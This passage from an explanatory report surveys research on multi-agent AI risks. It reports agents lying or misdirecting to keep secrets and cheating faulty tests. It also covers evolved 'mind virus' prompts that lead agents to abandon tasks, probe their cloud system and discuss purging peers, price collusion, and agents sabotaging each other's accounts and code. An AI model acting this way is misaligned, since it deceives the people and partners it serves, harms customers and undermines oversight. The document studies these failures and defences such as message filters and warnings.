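The main results come from seven open-weight models, with 140 agents in 70 runs. The agents had instructions not to reveal what employees had shared privately, but none to deceive anyone. Of the 135 that tried to avoid Bob, 107 deceived the others. Of these, 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 misdirected by presenting a true consideration as if it were their real reason. These statements were true but led the listener to the wrong conclusion, like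 the promises that steered a cautious player in Artemov and Prud'homme's example.

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi then varied the instruction about confidentiality:

| Instruction to keep confidences | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made false claims | Misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| Medium | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong | 1% | 28% | 41% |

The strong instruction protected the secret almost completely, but agents deceived more often than they did with no instruction. Adding an instruction never to lie didn't help. In a test with 100 agents, 30 made false claims with this instruction and 28 without it. Many of the agents that deceived acknowledged in their reasoning that a statement was false or misleading, then argued that it was acceptable.

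Some agents revealed the secret while technically following their instructions. They checked that a message didn't name Bob, but then wrote that the pairing on his task was a "hard constraint", which let any reader work out whom they meant. An agent from the software group could similarly leave out a customer's name but describe the order in enough detail to identify the customer.

The agents didn't get the work done through secrecy and deception either. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid assignment of tasks, and the rest usually failed because neither agent would give way. Fewer agents made false claims when they ran on the two closed models, 4 of 20 with Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a variant that gave Alice's agent a meeting it could easily have moved, GPT-5.6 Sol used the meeting as an excuse in 8 of 10 runs.

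These rates come from a single scenario that Taraz and colleagues designed to leave no easy way out. The agents worked for the same company, and their employees' wishes were incompatible. Two trading groups would have more freedom, since either can decline a deal. Even so, if an owner only orders an agent to keep secrets, the agent may lie to protect them, and a partner that discovers the lie may conclude that the whole group is exploitative. It would be safer to give the agent an honest refusal to use, such as "we don't discuss our customers", and to accept the same answer from the other group.

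### A public test

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is paying for much of the work on these tools. It funded Bottazzi and Park's experiment and gave £2.4 million to the research centre that is tying data to its sources. It also funded an exploratory project, described in Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, on whether AI agents that distrust each other can negotiate contracts and keep to them.

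All of this is part of Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), the programme funds open-source tools, basic research and an Arena where agents will compete in public, with an initial prize pool of £8 million. In each challenge, agents will receive a task and a set of security rules, such as data they must not leak. ARIA will score them on both, so an agent can't win by revealing everything or by refusing to reveal anything. Some teams will enter agents whose only aim is to make the others break their rules.

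In February 2026, ARIA expected the Arena to be live by the fourth quarter of the year, but the programme's current page, ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, gives an opening date of early 2027. ARIA has published an initial specification and is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. The Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy, trading, making payments, operating machines and selling real products.

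Until it opens, there is little evidence of how well any of these tools withstand determined attackers. ARIA also lists dangers that could come with success. For example, agents skilled in cryptography might use it to collude against people.

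## Harm that arrives through contact

Deposits, small trials and sealed exchanges protect a group from a partner that cheats. Contact can cause two other harms even when both sides deliver everything they promised. What the computing group's agents read may change how they behave afterwards. Once the two groups trust each other, they may also cooperate on something that hurts people outside the deal.

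### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

A mind virus is an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on to other agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built several and tested how far they spread. They began with a pool of prompts that told an agent to hold a belief and spread it. A language model then rewrote the prompts over many generations, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. They used an open model for the rewriting because Claude models refused.

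The first test involved six coding agents that shared files and a task list. One started with the virus in its instructions and could do nothing but message the others. Two of the four beliefs were fairly harmless: that AI systems deserve moral consideration, and that whales need protection. The other two were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should rule over humans.

Papadopoulos and colleagues counted infections using the notes that each agent kept for itself. Near the end of a run, they told the agents that their context (the text they were working from) would soon disappear, and gave them one more turn to write down what to keep. Another model then scored the notes from 0 to 3. Only a 3, meaning that the notes clearly argued for the belief, counted as an infection. This test can miss an agent that takes up an idea but keeps poor notes, as DeepSeek V3.2 seems to have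 done with AI welfare.

The harmless beliefs spread among agents built on almost every model. The belief in AI rule spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. An agent has to act against its safety training to adopt a harmful idea, so work that makes models refuse harmful requests also slows harmful viruses.

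An infection could redirect the whole team. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents started a project to translate whale calls. In another, Gemini 3 Flash agents that had adopted the belief in AI rule stopped their assigned work, wrote scripts to keep the message in place, and discussed "purging" a colleague that had not joined. The most harmful actions were rare. Agents probed the cloud system they ran on in 1 of 20 runs.

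The viruses spread much less when the infected agent could message only one colleague, which could then message the rest. In the original arrangement, the infected agent had done much of the spreading itself. Now the virus had to get an agent with ordinary instructions and its own work to pass it on, and it usually failed. The viruses had also evolved in teams where every agent could message every other, so they had not been selected for their ability to spread through an intermediary.

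The second test was a chain of meetings between pairs of agents, in which each newly infected agent then met a new one, for up to ten steps. After each meeting, the system wiped the agents' context, so the virus could survive only in their files. One of these files described the agent's character and goals, and the system loaded it into the agent's instructions each time the agent started.

Beliefs often changed as they spread between agents. One virus that started out about AI rights lost that subject and kept only a promise to treat the next mind as real. Another began with American dominance and ended with concern for the kind of computer the agents ran on. These viruses spread just as well after losing their original message. Viruses kept their content best when they included an instruction to copy the text word for word.

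Other viruses in the chain contained instructions to act, from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. An agent with the virus in its character file passed it on 55% of the time. When the virus was in some other file, the rate was only 17%, because agents often woke up and never mentioned it. The number of carriers grows if each one meets two uninfected agents at the 55% rate, or six at the 17% rate.

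Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again immune, and it deleted the virus from its own character file and warned the next agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly. But GPT-5.4, which had resisted the belief in AI rule, was about as susceptible to these action viruses as Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that rejects one virus may accept another, and more capable models are not always safer.

The best protection was a short warning in the character file about "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". Almost no warned agents became infected, even after Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to evolve viruses to get past the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the virus from its own files. Having a task also helped, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and didn't pass the virus on.

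Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. The viruses take effort to build and often fail on other models. Attackers also have easier options, since taking over one agent is usually enough to reach a machine the whole team shares. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their usual method produced no virus that spread through posts. On the real Moltbook they found several attempts, none very successful. They expect the risk to grow as companies give specialised agents separate permissions. An established virus would be hard to remove, because any agent still carrying it could infect the others again.

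These results weaken the case for refusing to read anything an outsider sends. A resistant model and a brief warning stopped nearly every attack in these tests, although a skilled attacker might build a better one.

### Bad behaviour that spreads without a virus

Agents can also change through ordinary dealings. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, ran over 3,500 five-round games. In each round, three agents talked and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after each game, an agent with ordinary instructions answered yes-or-no questions about its character. In some games, the other two agents also had ordinary instructions. In others, one of them had instructions to win by any means, including lying, and the other had instructions to value cooperation.

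The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the ordinary agent gave Machiavellian answers, which favour manipulating others.

| Model | All players ordinary | One malicious and one benevolent opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −9 | −8 |

A malicious player had a large effect on Llama. For DeepSeek, more than half of the change appeared without one, so competition was partly responsible. Repeating the agent's instructions before every turn made both models worse. Adding statements that matched the answers the agent gave before the game, such as one about treating people kindly, removed most of the change. But these changes were measured with a questionnaire, and models' answers about themselves can be a poor guide to what they do.

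In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) measured behaviour directly. They gave 1,260 agents, built on seven models, coding tasks with one faulty test that a program could pass only by cheating. A scripted teammate then either admitted to cheating, said it had left the test failing and reported the problem, or said nothing.

Agents cheated 62.9% of the time with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a cheating one and 55.7% with an honest one, so the honest example had about twice the effect of the bad one. The teammate made a difference only to models that did not already consistently cheat or consistently refrain from cheating. The cheating teammate had more influence on the excuses agents gave. Among agents that cheated, the share that called cheating normal rose from 3.4% to 13.7%. When agents were told that a human auditor would read their chat, they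 discussed their tasks against the rules twice as often.

A group may find it easier to keep a bad idea out than to remove it later. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, simulated 30 agents that heard forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. They kept adding agents permanently committed to a forecast until the whole population believed it. When they removed this pressure, everyone went on believing it. Implausible forecasts showed the widest gap between how hard they were to establish and how easily they persisted. Closed groups are usually tightly knit, and forecasts spread further in tightly knit networks, reaching 67% of agents on average compared with 43% in random networks. However, the models were very small, and nothing depended on the forecasts.

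Models have also complied with harmful requests from fellow agents. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that every model they tested could turn an overseeing agent's rejection into approval.

### More trust and more disclosure

A group that trusts its partner may tell it too much. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,488 conversations in which one agent held sensitive information and another needed part of it. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needed only a team's total payroll, but the agent holding the information could also reveal names, salaries and home addresses. Xu and colleagues set the holder's trust in the requester at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and counted how often the holder revealed more than the task required.

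| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues report that agents also completed more tasks as trust rose, and so describe a trade-off between success and safety. The evidence for this gain is weak, because the success rates they give for Llama are identical to its over-disclosure rates. Part of the rise in disclosure was also built into the experiment, since a higher trust setting relaxed the rules on refusing and called for more detail. The partner did nothing to earn the trust. The study is therefore better evidence of the effects of an owner loosening an agent's rules than of the effects of trust growing through honest trade.

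Two defences reduced the problem. One divided the sensitive information among several agents, and the other had a guardian agent check what the holder was about to say. At the highest trust setting, dividing the information cut Llama's rate from 71% to 38%, and the guardian cut it to 36%. But at the lowest setting, dividing the information raised the rate from 5% to 15%, because the agents had to exchange more messages to put the answer together.

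A record of good fixes gives the computing group a reason to trade more nights with the software group, but not to tell it more about customers. The computing group can raise the limit on trade without changing its rules on information.

### Deals at other people's expense

Customers whose details an agent reveals have no say in the deal between the two groups. Neither do people harmed by collusion, which *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) defines as some agents coordinating "at the expense of other participants".

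Suppose the computing and software groups both sell program testing to ten small firms, and each job costs the seller 10. While the groups compete, they charge 11, and each makes a profit of 5 a month from five customers. If they agree to charge 15, each makes 25, and the customers together pay 40 more a month for the same amount of testing.

This pact has the same structure as honest trade. Either group could break it by charging 14 and taking all ten customers, which would earn it 40. The other would earn nothing, 5 less than under competition. Each group gains 20 if its partner keeps to the pact and loses 5 if its partner doesn't, so it needs trust of only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the original exchange of fixes and computing. Repeated dealings and deposits would make the pact more dependable, just as they do for honest trade. A sealed negotiation that protects a group's secrets would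 also hide a price agreement from everyone else.

Agents have reached such agreements without being told to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts another case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents in a test of running a business and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

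Collusion can also outlast its cause. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work and had started waiving a rule they could not satisfy. They kept waiving it after the reward for doing so ended. When a new agent replaced one of the pair while the reward continued, the two began to collude again, and on two of three models they did so faster than two new agents. The habit persisted through the agents' memories, so an owner who replaces one agent may also have to clear the other's records.

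Agents can also do damage by fighting. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

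How these fights ended depended on the model. Agents built on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained their conflicting instructions, cleaned up and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents made peace at some users' expense by holding a contest between the three versions, after which the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

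Groups may be less ethical than their members in other ways. Anthropic found that agents working together in simulated consultancies and software teams reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses a real incident in which OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate an attack on another company's systems. Some agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that the agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, so it is unclear how much the group changed them.

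Training agents to protect themselves can make them more harmful to others. Anderson describes how Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a simulated market. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either.

More trust between the computing and software groups could still benefit outsiders, for example by getting faults fixed sooner in programs that many people use. Whether it does depends on what the groups do with that trust, which can't be learned from their record of keeping promises to each other.

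### Ways to stay partly open

A group doesn't have to choose between refusing all contact and accepting every message. Four partial barriers limit different harms.

| Barrier | Harm it mainly limits | Trade it gives up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow message formats | Manipulation and hidden instructions | Deals that don't fit the form | Simulated attacks on personal assistants |
| One outward-facing agent | An idea spreading through the group | Speed, and direct contact between specialists | Indirect, from teams with a go-between |
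| Warnings | Mind viruses | Possibly, useful messages that look suspicious | Direct tests on several viruses |
| A less permeable market | Losses and crises that reach people outside | Some exchanges with the wider economy | Argument only |

**Narrow message formats** leave an outsider little room to persuade. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that turns each incoming message into a fixed set of entries, such as a price per night and a star rating. An ordinary program checks every entry and deletes anything the format doesn't allow. It also replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", since a sender could hide an instruction in a hotel's name. A second filter makes outgoing information vaguer, for example by giving a user's home address as "the Paris area".

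Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters with 864 attacks on assistants that dealt with travel, property and insurance agents. With GPT-5, the success rate fell from 84% to 10% for attacks on privacy, and from 60% to 3% for attacks meant to manipulate the assistant's actions. The assistants did their tasks at least as well as before.

Such formats work where both sides know in advance what they need to discuss. They suit the standard entries in the store that the computing and software groups use, but they would block a new kind of deal that has no form yet. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) suggests a looser version, in which agents can send some free text through a filter and agree on formal contracts for valuable work. Even the strictest format can carry a false test result, and it does little against collusion, because agents that can see one another's prices can match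 them without exchanging messages.

**One outward-facing agent** would read everything from outside and pass on only what the others need. In the six-agent teams, a virus that had to go through a go-between usually stopped there. Those viruses had evolved for direct contact, though, and others that evolved to spread over two steps moved steadily through long chains. A go-between would therefore probably slow a virus but not reliably stop it. It would offer more protection if it could pass on only standard entries and ran on a separate machine, since an infected agent on a shared machine could alter the others' files directly. But all ten of the computing group's agents would have to wait for one agent to handle their outside business.

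**Warnings** take almost no effort, and of the four they have the strongest evidence of working against mind viruses. But infection rates don't measure how many honest offers warned agents also reject. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's experiment, agents told to be highly sceptical never accepted a forecast, no matter how plausible it was or how many peers endorsed it.

Anthropic's experiments show why general suspicion is a poor remedy. In one, agents had to notice that one of four sources sometimes lied, and newer models did this better. In another, one agent in a group held facts that should have changed everyone's mind. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups built on other models. More scepticism would help agents catch the unreliable source, but it would also make them less likely to accept the facts that should change their minds.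 It would be safer to warn the computing group's agents about text containing instructions to pass it on than about outsiders in general.

**A less permeable market** is the only one of the four aimed mainly at protecting third parties. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define permeability as how far events inside a market of AI agents can affect the economy outside, and vice versa. They fear that losses among agents could spill over to people in a repeat of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that many blame on automated trading programs. One remedy they suggest is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

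They don't recommend sealing the market completely, because a sealed market "would be useless" to people. How permeable the market is depends on many people's choices, so no single owner can set it. None of this rests on experiments. Limiting permeability would do little about agents that collude against others inside the same market.

The owners of the two groups could apply the idea by letting their agents trade only in credits for nights and fixes, and by limiting how many credits either side can owe. A failed deal would then hurt the groups but not their customers. Customers would still install the fixes, however, so the owners would have to test each one to protect customers as well as themselves.
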